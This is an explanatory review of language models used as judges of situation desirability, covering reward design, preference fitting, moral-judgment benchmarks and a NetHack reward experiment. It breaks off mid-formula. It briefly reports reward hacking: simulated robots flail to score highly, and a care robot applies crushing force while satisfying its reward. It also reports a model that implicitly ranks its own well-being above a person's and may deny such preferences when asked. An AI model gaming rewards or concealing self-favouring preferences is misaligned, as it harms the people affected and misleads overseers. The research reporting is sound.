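# Language models as a proxy for common sense in judging how desirable a situation is

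## What it means to judge a situation, and why an agent needs it

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then, in most cases, to follow instructions. People often write about what they want, fear and regret, so the model contains a good deal of information about which situations are good and which are bad. It also contains much of what people call common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of what things are for, what usually follows from what, and what people generally want. Researchers have tried to use this knowledge by asking language models to judge situations, either in place of a human rater or to guide another program that has to act.

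Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents in the video game NetHack on a language model's preferences. *Motif*, their paper, illustrates why a program might need this guidance with the example of one that has to open a locked door and comes across a key. A person would see at once that the key is worth picking up, but a program that starts with no knowledge of the world has no more reason to pick it up than to walk into a wall. It can discover the connection only by happening to carry the key to the door.

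Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on knowledge of this sort. They built a small platform game with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, and recruited 120 people to play each version without being told the goal. In the ordinary version, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door, and the average player finished in 1.8 minutes. When the objects were redrawn as plain coloured blocks, with the same rules, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door. The average time rose to 4.3 minutes, and the average number of deaths rose from 3.3 to 11.1. Common sense slowed players down when appearances were misleading. In a version that showed the dangers as coins and ice cream, and the key and door as a spike and an enemy, players took 6.1 minutes, longer than with the plain blocks.

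Dubey and colleagues had to use a simpler game, without a key, to compare people with a learning program. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty, who played a version with scrambled textures, needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. A program that learned by trial and error, with a built-in bonus for curiosity, took about 4 million actions on either version. Scrambling the textures made little difference to the program because it had no prior knowledge of pictures to rely on.

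### Agents, rewards and values

Programs of this kind are agents. They observe their surroundings, choose an action, observe the result and choose again. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a short introduction to the field, sets out the vocabulary. An agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, which gives every possible action a probability in each situation. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent accumulates more reward over time. A reward grades the action the agent took without indicating which other action would have been better.

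A *value function* is a forecast of the total. The value of a situation under a given policy is the reward that the agent can expect to accumulate from there on, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks rewards the later they come:

V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here s is the situation and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards after the next step, the one after it, and so on. A situation can have a high value even if reaching it gives no reward. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) includes a test environment made of a grid of tiles, where the agent must find a key, carry it to a locked door, open the door and walk to a goal tile in the next room. Only the goal tile gives a reward, so picking up the key gives none. Suppose that the agent's policy will bring it to the goal on the tenth step from now, for a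 reward of 1, and that γ is 0.9. Holding the key then has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If the policy instead moves the agent at random, so that it hardly ever opens the door, the value of holding the key is close to zero.

An untrained agent wanders, and it has to reach the goal at least once before any earlier step can get credit for the success. Barto calls the task of working out which of those steps mattered the credit-assignment problem. If the goal is N correct actions away, the time it takes to reach it by acting at random grows exponentially with N. A notorious example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward is a key that the agent can reach only after getting past ladders, a rope and an enemy. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward in the game about once every half a million steps. *Exploration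 in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard learning agent of the period still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames.

Agents have since become much better at such games without help from language. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent that discovers its own reusable skills, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder, from the structure of its observations. The paper reports the best results yet on ten hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, with some of the largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent can evidently do without common sense if it is free to explore. But it has to try something before it can learn whether it was worthwhile, and outside a game that may be slow, expensive or dangerous.

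### Why writing the reward by hand goes wrong

The obvious remedy is to reward more steps, with a point for the key and another for the door. This is easy enough for one door, but Klissarov and colleagues objected that nobody can supply such knowledge by hand for every task, and that even for a single difficult task, designers mostly guess and revise. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes a small survey, conducted by correspondence, of how researchers designed the rewards in eight publications on self-driving cars. In all eight cases, the researchers said they wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at the driving, and adjusted the weights or the terms until the driving looked satisfactory.

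A reward produced this way fits the cases its designer had in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the agent will meet other cases, such as a new type of terrain, where pursuing the same reward may lead to behaviour the designer never wanted. They proposed treating the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants.

A reward can also fail in the environment it was designed for. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods in which a language model writes a reward as code, sees how a policy trained on it behaves, and revises the code. The researchers scored the resulting policies with the reference rewards that came with each benchmark, and found that those rewards were themselves easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Some simulated humanoids earned high scores for walking and crawling by flailing.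 To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable scores. In a simulation of patient care, a robot arm did well on the reference reward for scratching an itch while at one point applying over 3 kilonewtons to the patient's arm, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

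### Desirable for whom, and for what

The robot did scratch the itch, so whether it brought about a desirable situation depends on what "desirable" means. It can mean that the situation is pleasant for the person in it, that it is morally acceptable, or that it brings a stated goal closer.

A vaccination shows how these judgments can differ. A nurse gives a child an injection with the parents' consent. The child dislikes it, most people would call it acceptable, and it serves the goal of protecting the child from a disease. If the patient were instead a competent adult who had refused the injection, the pain and the protection would be the same, but the moral judgment would change. If the parents consent but the goal is for the father to be at work by nine, the visit to the clinic is a setback. A rating of "seven out of ten" for a vaccination therefore means very little until somebody has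 said whether it measures pleasantness, moral acceptability or progress toward a goal. Desirability is how good a situation is *for* a stated person or goal. The key beside the locked door is desirable only in the sense that it brings a goal nearer, since it is neither pleasant nor morally right or wrong.

Many real tasks involve several aims at once. One test case in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) is the choice of lockdown rules in a pandemic. A judge may have to compare a long, strict lockdown that leads to few critical cases with looser rules that lead to more. Knowing more about epidemics will improve the forecast of each outcome, but which outcome is better depends on how much one minds illness compared with confinement.

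### How comparisons become numbers

A *judge* is a language model that rates or compares situations but does not act on them. In many experiments it is given only a *caption*, a short text describing what happened. This division of labour is appealing partly because judging is often easier than acting. Training, however, needs a reward. *Motif*, a blog post on the NetHack work from the Quebec institute Mila, describes a reward as a single number for how desirable a situation is, but a judge that compares two captions produces only a choice between them.

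The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess ratings rest on the same idea. Every situation x has a score r(x), and the scores fix how likely the judge is to prefer one situation to another:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Let a be finding a key, with a score of 2, and b be bumping into a wall, with a score of 0.5. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the model gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82, that the judge chooses the key. If the scores were equal, the probability would be one half.

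In practice, the calculation starts from the judge's labels and works back to the scores. The judge labels many pairs of situations, and a fitting procedure looks for the scores that would make those labels most probable. If a small network produces the scores, it can also score situations the judge never compared, and an agent can use those scores as reward.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 102 and 100.5 would also give 0.82. The scale has no natural zero, so a score shows only how a situation compares with others, and a positive score does not mean that the situation is good. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent in a fairly strict sense. If a beats b 82 per cent of the time and b beats c 82 per cent of the time, then a has to beat c about 95 per cent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of a judge that prefers a to b,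 b to c and c to a.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as a standard assumption with known limits. It assumes a particular pattern of noise, and researchers adopted it with human choices in mind. For labels from a language model, they tried a simpler rule, which requires the preferred situation to have the higher score and tied situations to have equal scores. A solver then searches for weights that satisfy every label. They had a practical reason to use comparisons, because in their three simulated tasks (lockdown rules, insulin doses for diabetes patients, and motorway driving), rewards fitted to a language model's comparisons came closer to the intended reward than rewards that a language model wrote outright. Even with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, a model that wrote the reward outright often got no closer to it than one with no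 description.

### What the word "proxy" claims

Calling a judge a proxy for common sense means claiming that its ranking of situations matches a careful person's closely enough for its intended use.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how closely their fitted rewards tracked a known reward function across 500 recorded runs. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Perfect agreement gives 1 and complete reversal gives −1. Common sense provides no such known function to compare against, and careful people disagree. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors rated clips of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had done the task, but only at 0.54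 on whether it had done so in the way they would expect. Two raters, both of them authors, are too few to support a general figure, but the direction is believable, because it is easier to agree that a door is open than that somebody opened it properly. Where people differ this much, no judge can track all of them closely.

Their ratings also suggest that how well a judge does depends on what it can see. For robot arms doing simple manual tasks, where success is mostly visible, the human ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score. The correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist patients, and the researchers attribute the drop to quantities such as contact force, which a video hardly shows. They suspect that a model judging the same clips would struggle too.

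How accurate a judge needs to be depends on how its scores are used. If it only nudges an exploring agent towards keys and doors, it can make a fair number of mistakes, since the agent will soon find that some keys open nothing. It needs to be far more accurate if its scores are the only reward, because training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, mistakes included. And if its ranking replaces a patient's own say about how hard a robot may press on her arm, it needs to reflect her preferences rather than the average person's. Whether a language model can serve as the proxy thus depends on whether it has enough knowledge about the situation, whether the caption includes what matters, whether its ranking stays accurate when training pushes an agent towards its errors, and whether it ranks by the values of the people it stands in for.

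## What language models know about good and bad outcomes in everyday life

A language model can stand in for common sense only if it can distinguish outcomes people welcome from those they dread. Everyday events are convenient for testing this because each takes only a sentence or two to describe, and almost anyone can say whether they would like it to happen to them. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, the dataset on which much of this research is based. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, four of which cover justice, duty, character, and everyday right and wrong. The fifth, the utilitarianism task, asks how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, because utilitarians hold that we should bring about as much well-being as possible, and pleasure and pain strongly affect well-being.

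### Ranking events by pleasantness

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote short first-person scenarios and ranked them from most to least pleasant, taking the point of view of a typical person from the United States. Some scenarios share their first sentence, so their ranking depends on a small difference. Seven other workers re-ranked each set, and the researchers kept it only if a majority agreed with every comparison between neighbouring scenarios, which left about 23,000 pairs.

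In one pair of scenarios, somebody eats an apple that looked sweet but is sour. In the less pleasant version, they eat a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent, instead of the apple. In another pair, somebody goes on a first date, and their mother insists either on getting text messages during the date or on coming along. The text messages are less bad, but recognizing why requires some knowledge of dates.

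Hendrycks and colleagues trained existing language models further on these pairs. The model reads one scenario s and produces one number, U(s), its estimate of how pleasant the scenario is. If workers ranked s₁ above s₂, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The σ term is the Bradley-Terry probability that s₁ is the more pleasant scenario. If the apple scores 1 and the detergent −2, the difference is 3, σ(3) is about 0.95, and the loss is about 0.05. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 3.05, and training would make a large correction. In the test, the model scores each scenario separately, and a pair counts as correct if the more pleasant scenario has the higher score, so random guessing gets half the pairs right on average.

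In 2020, BERT-large, a mid-sized language model of the period, ranked 74.6 per cent of the test pairs correctly. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, reached 81.9 per cent. GPT-3, a far larger model given only a few sample ratings in its prompt, reached 73.7 per cent. A crude method that averages the meanings of a scenario's words, ignoring their order, reached 67.9 per cent, so recognising unpleasant words was enough for a good part of the test. The researchers therefore made a harder test from examples that two small models tended to get wrong. On that test, BERT-large scored 49.1 per cent, no better than guessing, and ALBERT-xxlarge scored 67.4 per cent.

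Some of the individual scores were absurd. RoBERTa-large, which ranked 79.5 per cent of the ordinary test pairs correctly, scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,000 at 14.9, so an agent that used these scores as its reward would have had reason to turn down the extra $1,000. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. Pair accuracy can be fairly high despite such errors because it depends on which pairs are in the test.

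### Pleasantness in models that nobody trained for it

When a model has been trained on thousands of labelled pairs, it is hard to tell whether its knowledge of what people find pleasant was already there or came from the labels. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this knowledge in the embeddings of models without that training. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists.

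1. They put each scenario into a prompt, such as a question about how pleasant it is, or left the scenario as it stood.
2. They had the model turn the prompt into an embedding. For text-embedding-ada-002, a model from OpenAI, this is a list of 1,536 numbers.
3. They put the numbers on a common scale and looked for the direction along which the embeddings differ most from one another. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The calculation makes no use of the labels, so it has no information about which scenario in a pair workers found more pleasant.
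4. They took the difference between two scenarios' positions along the component and fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns this difference into a probability that the first scenario is the more pleasant one.

With only one component, the last step learns only which end of the line is pleasant and where to put the cut-off. Even so, the first component of text-embedding-ada-002 ranked 73.9 per cent of the test pairs correctly when the prompt was just the scenario. BERT-large reached 74.6 per cent after training on the entire training set. Pleasantness, or something close to it, was apparently the main way the model's representations of these scenarios differed.

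Using 300 components, Freire and colleagues reached 81.84 per cent accuracy, level with ALBERT-xxlarge. The formula then has 300 weights to set, so more of its accuracy comes from the labels. Larger models never did worse than smaller ones in the same family with 300 components, but they sometimes did with a single component, as in Microsoft's DeBERTa family. Freire and colleagues think the 300-component pattern is more representative, because accuracy depended less on the choice of prompt when they used more components, but they were cautious about the trend.

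The result is a little less striking than it sounds. Workers wrote the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, whereas in an ordinary collection of sentences the direction of greatest variation might reflect topic. The 73.9 per cent figure also comes from a favourable combination of model and prompt, one of many the researchers tried. Still, one direction probably could not do this well if the model had learned nothing about what people enjoy.

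An experiment on a much stronger model, described in *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), supports this reading. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short stories whose characters felt one of 171 emotions, and calculated a direction for each emotion from the model's internal activity. The first principal component of these directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are. Williams argues that such findings do not establish anything like pleasure or pain in the model, since a model that only attributes feelings to others, or makes value judgments, might produce the same results. Attributing feelings to others is the ability that matters when a model is used as a judge.

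### How closely recent models match people

ETHICS soon became easier for language models. Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which GPT-4 reached 88 per cent accuracy on it through prompting alone. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison. The researchers selected 500 items, 100 from each part of ETHICS, and left out those that a reader could settle from plain facts or word choice. From the utilitarianism part, they kept pairs that required weighing overall welfare. Three annotators from a pool of five relabelled each item, and the researchers counted how often a model's answer matched the majority's.

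| Model | Comparing welfare | Everyday right and wrong | Justice | All five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.9% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.9% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemma 27B | 87.9% | 92.0% | 73.0% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 12B | 50.5% | 91.0% | 81.0% | 78.5% |

Each column except the last covers only about a hundred items, so the gap between 91.9 and 87.9 per cent on welfare is about four pairs and probably means nothing. But Gemma 12B, a small open model, handled everyday right and wrong as well as Claude did and was no better than chance at comparing welfare, so a model that judges one kind of desirability well may not judge another well. The figures are not directly comparable with those of 2020, because the items and labels are different and the new models chose between two options instead of scoring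 each scenario separately.

Two human annotators agreed on 88.1 per cent of the items, so the leading models matched the majority about as often as one person matched another. A majority is somewhat easier to match, though, because individual mistakes affect it less.

Studies that use rating scales have found even closer agreement about moral acceptability. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. In the best-known one, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 actions, from yelling at a server to seriously harming somebody, and found a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. Dillion's group later found that people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of ordinary Americans or an expert ethicist. This is weaker evidence here, because people may like an explanation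 for its style.

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a model they first presented in 2021, specifically on moral judgments from a large crowd of people. According to Schröder and colleagues, Delphi outperformed GPT-4 and handled small changes of context well, but inherited the biases and cultural limitations of its training data. Jiang and colleagues recommended combining such models with systems that state moral principles explicitly.

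### What high agreement can hide

Part of the agreement comes from how researchers choose their items. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases, so they kept a short example about right and wrong only if at least four of five workers gave it the same label. They took the longer examples from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and required 95 per cent of the votes to go the same way. A high score on such items shows that a model can predict people's judgments when nearly everyone agrees.

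They also collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which the vote had split roughly evenly, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about the clear cases. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen contested post would get a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one. Chance is 50 per cent, and the three models reached 56, 58 and 69 per cent. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. Recognising contested cases matters for a model used as a judge, because otherwise it will give firm answers to questions on which people are evenly divided.

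Familiar wording may also have inflated the scores. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios in Dillion's study resembled text the models had seen in training, so they changed the meaning of 30 of them by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They asked 400 people in the United States to rate either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and kept the answers of the 374 who passed an attention check. Four models rated both versions. The table gives the average ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini for some of the changes.

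| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly *neighbour* → an elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray *cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

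All four models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. People's ratings changed by 2.2 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments, did about as well as the ordinary Llama model it was built on.

People disagreed more about the new scenarios, which are odd, but random variation among the raters can't explain the drop. With nearly 190 people per version, an average rating should be accurate to within a few tenths of a point, while the human averages for the new scenarios range from −1.87 to 3.01. The instructions said explicitly that strange words were not mistakes, so a model should not have taken "shave" for a typing error. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to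 similar strings of words and not to similar meanings. That seems too strong for their data, since Llama's ratings shifted almost three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's, and none of the four models was designed to reason at length before answering. The experiment does show that a correlation of 0.99 on familiar scenarios doesn't guarantee a similar correlation on unfamiliar ones.

Averages also hide disagreement among people. For the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners, the human ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale eight points long, so some people strongly approved and others strongly condemned it. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07. Someone who saw only the model's ratings would not know that the question was controversial.

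A model can also reach the same judgment as people for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues asked annotators and models to choose reasons for many of their answers. In one item, a driver says that he doesn't have to pay cash at the toll booth because he stole the car. All annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across excuses of this kind, the annotators' most frequent choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time.

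For everyday wrongs, where annotators could select several principles, models and people differed less than the paper's title suggests. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles that two raters both chose, divided by the number that either chose. It was 0.35 between models and people, but only 0.42 among people. The contrast over excuses is better evidence. If the theft drives the model's verdict on the toll booth, the model might well accept an innocent excuse that is equally irrelevant to the toll. However, Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

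*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports a similar split in judgments of whistleblowers. People and five models considered someone who either stayed silent about wrongdoing or reported it internally, externally or publicly. The models' moral judgments resembled people's, but the motives they attributed to the person did not. The correlations between models and people compare only four averages, one for each course of action, so they test little more than whether a model ranks the four in roughly the same order as people do.

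### Answers that change with the question

Someone who thinks it would be wrong to tell a friend's secret should give consistent answers to "Should I tell?" and "Should I keep quiet?". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models often answer such pairs of questions inconsistently. Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to models and to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. In the others, where following a moral rule conflicted with achieving the better overall result, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a stronger tendency to favour doing nothing.

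In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most models also tended to answer "no" however a question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. People did not show this tendency. In the preprint of the same work, GPT-4o was the only model without it. In a third study, with 491 people, the researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, so the biases are not limited to far-fetched philosophical cases. They then compared models with and without the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from that training.

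A judge with an omission bias could penalize an agent for intervening but not for standing by. The bias towards "no" seems easier to avoid, by asking which of two situations is better, but the labels given to the options also affect the answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers considerably. They concluded that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted the results, and that those studies' conclusions about models' moral judgments did not hold.

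Their warning applies to much of the older literature. For example, Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though they tended to be more uncompromising. The broad preferences are plausible enough, but differences of degree are harder to trust if changing a label can change the answers.

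### Preferences over states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. To guard against order effects, they asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. The answers show how a model ranks outcomes when nobody has told it whose interests count, rather than whether people would find those outcomes pleasant or acceptable.

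To turn the choices into scores, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, this one allows the model to be more settled about some outcomes than about others.

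Scores assigned to situations reproduced the choices of larger models more accurately. For the largest models, the probability of a circular preference, which no set of scores can reproduce, was below 1 per cent. This is encouraging for turning a judge's comparisons into a reward. Larger models also came closer to valuing an intermediate situation by where it was likely to lead, roughly as a person values a key for what it might open. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 small scenarios in which each of two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with some probability. The effect disappeared when they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

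A consistent ranking can still be one that few people would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve to the answers for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for the country. The numbers at which two countries' curves have the same height give how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in the other. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan, and that it put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

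The exact ratio of ten to one is doubtful, partly because a logarithmic curve turns a modest but consistent preference into a large ratio. If two countries have the same a, a difference in b of only 2.3 times a produces a factor of ten. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they could only call the lives equal by choosing inconsistently. But even a small, consistent bias is a defect in a judge, and ordinary tests of agreement would not reveal it because they contain few questions of this kind.

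Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of larger models resembled one another more closely, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. If so, taking a vote among several models would not remove their shared errors. The convergence has limits, however. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people with different protected characteristics. All nine had significant biases, but the groups they favoured varied with the model and the dilemma. Openly available models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups.

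### Whose everyday life

ETHICS judged pleasantness by the standard of "a typical person from the United States", and the workers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues made one check across cultures, which did not cover pleasantness. Ten English-speaking workers in India labelled each short example about right and wrong, and the majority agreed with the original label 93.9 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that many of the remaining differences came from idioms and misunderstandings. The result suggests that judgements of the clearest cases hold across cultures, which is to be expected because the examples had already been selected for consensus.

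Machidon and colleagues' annotators had a broadly Central European background, and the leading models' judgments closely matched theirs on items that English-speaking workers had written. This is also mildly reassuring, but five annotators can't represent a region, and the cultures involved are fairly similar.

The studies that Schröder and colleagues review disagree. Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's moral judgments agreed well with people's in a variety of cultural settings. Kwok and colleagues found that models failed to reproduce cultural diversity even when the prompt told them what kind of person to imitate. Both findings can be true if a model gets widely shared judgments right and misses the ones on which cultures differ. In that case, adding a nationality to the prompt won't make the model a reliable guide to what people in another country want, and anyone planning to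 use it there would have to compare its ratings with those of people who live there.

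## A language model's preferences as a reward in NetHack

A language model may rank everyday events much as people do and still be of no use to an agent. Klissarov and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences are useful by training agents in NetHack on its preferences between events in the game. In some experiments, the agents received no other reward.

NetHack is a 1987 game that people play in a text terminal, where letters and symbols stand for monsters, objects and walls. To win, the player must descend through about fifty dungeon levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the lowest one and carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a player whose character dies must start over. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training agents in games like this one, people often need years to win for the first time, even when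 they consult the game's wiki.

In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler and Nardelli presented software that lets learning programs play NetHack. They argued that the game was complex enough for long-term research on exploration and planning, but needed far less computing power than other complex environments to collect a lot of experience. At each step the program receives the map, figures such as the character's health, and a line of text. On about 10 to 20 per cent of screens, the line holds a message about something that has just happened, such as the character killing a monster, growing hungry or bumping into a wall. Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions for a language model to judge. The model did not receive the map or the character's health, so it had to rate an opening door the same way whether the character was in perfect health or close to death.

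The game also keeps a score, which rises when the player kills a monster, picks up gold or reaches a new level, but it is only a rough measure of progress. BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, introduced another measure for its *NetHack Learning Environment*. Epoch AI describes it as based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level (how powerful the character has become) that the player reaches. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language models to play NetHack, reports both this measure and the score. Klissarov and colleagues gave their main result as a score, so it is hard to compare with results on the newer measure.

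### Collecting and comparing messages

The researchers needed messages for the judge to compare. They trained a standard agent to maximise the game score for a billion steps, recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps, and repeated the process ten times. The collection includes both clumsy early play and better later play. It contains about 10 million screens, without the agents' actions or rewards. The researchers drew 500,000 random pairs from it.

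The judge was the largest chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. It has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its general instructions were to be an honest judge of good play and progress in NetHack. For each pair of messages, it had to describe what it knew about NetHack and the goal of the game, analyse both messages, and then choose the one more likely to mean progress towards that goal. It could answer 1, 2 or "None". The default prompt also included an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

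A short program searched each reply for the answer. If it found none, it queried the model again, and the researchers dropped the pair after a second failure. Most prompts produced a usable answer about 90 per cent of the time. In 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs, the two messages were identical, for example because both were empty, and the researchers recorded these as ties without querying the model.

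The language model could also have scored each message on its own instead of comparing messages. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of how agents learn reusable skills, explains the advantage of comparisons. When a language model judges a situation directly, it may detect success reliably, but its judgment is often too coarse to rank the situation among all the alternatives.

In one pair, the first message was "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." The second was "It's solid stone." Llama 2 first described the goal of the game as descending through the dungeon to reach the Amulet. It then reasoned that the staircase offered a chance to go deeper and the helmet might help in combat, while the second message indicated no such benefits, and it chose the first message.

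Klissarov and colleagues present this reply as an example of the judge looking ahead, and in a way it is. But one of the judge's two reasons was wrong, because a staircase up leads back towards the surface. The judge also misread the second message, "It's solid stone", when comparing it with an empty one. It took the message to describe the floor under the character, but the game displays it when the character bumps into a wall. The judge still answered "None", which seems right. Both answers were sensible despite the faulty reasoning, and the researchers kept only the answers.

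### From answers to a reward

Llama 2 70B is too slow to judge events while an agent plays. Klissarov and colleagues estimate that it takes about 72 hours on one GPU to compare 100,000 pairs of messages. An agent trains for two billion steps, so making one comparison per step at that speed would take more than a million GPU hours. The researchers therefore used Llama's answers to train a small network, the reward model, which reads a message character by character and produces a single score.

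Let r(a) and r(b) be the network's scores for two messages. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into a probability P(a preferred to b) that the judge would choose a. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of the following loss over all pairs.

| Judge's answer | Loss for the pair |
|---|---|
| a | −log P(a preferred to b) |
| b | −log P(b preferred to a) |
| neither | −½ [log P(a preferred to b) + log P(b preferred to a)] |

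When the judge clearly prefers one message, the loss is the one Hendrycks and colleagues used for their pairs of scenarios. It gets smaller as the judge's answer becomes more probable under the network's scores. A tie counts as half a vote for each message.

Suppose the network scores the staircase message at 1.5 and the stone message at −0.5. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the staircase is about 0.88. The judge did prefer it, so the loss is about 0.13. If the judge had answered "neither", the loss would have been 1.13 with these scores and 0.69 with equal scores, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. Klissarov and colleagues allowed ties because forcing the judge to choose when it is unsure adds mistakes to the data.

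The researchers trained the network on four fifths of the labelled pairs and used the rest to check its progress. Because the network learned from examples of killing many different monsters, it will probably also give a high score to killing a monster that was in none of the pairs.

They then modified the scores in three ways before using them as a reward. They shifted and rescaled them so that the average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. They set every score below the median to zero, since they considered differences at the low end too noisy to trust. Finally, they divided each score by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, which keeps the agent from pursuing the same event over and over. For a message m that has appeared N(m) times, with ε as the median score, the intrinsic reward is

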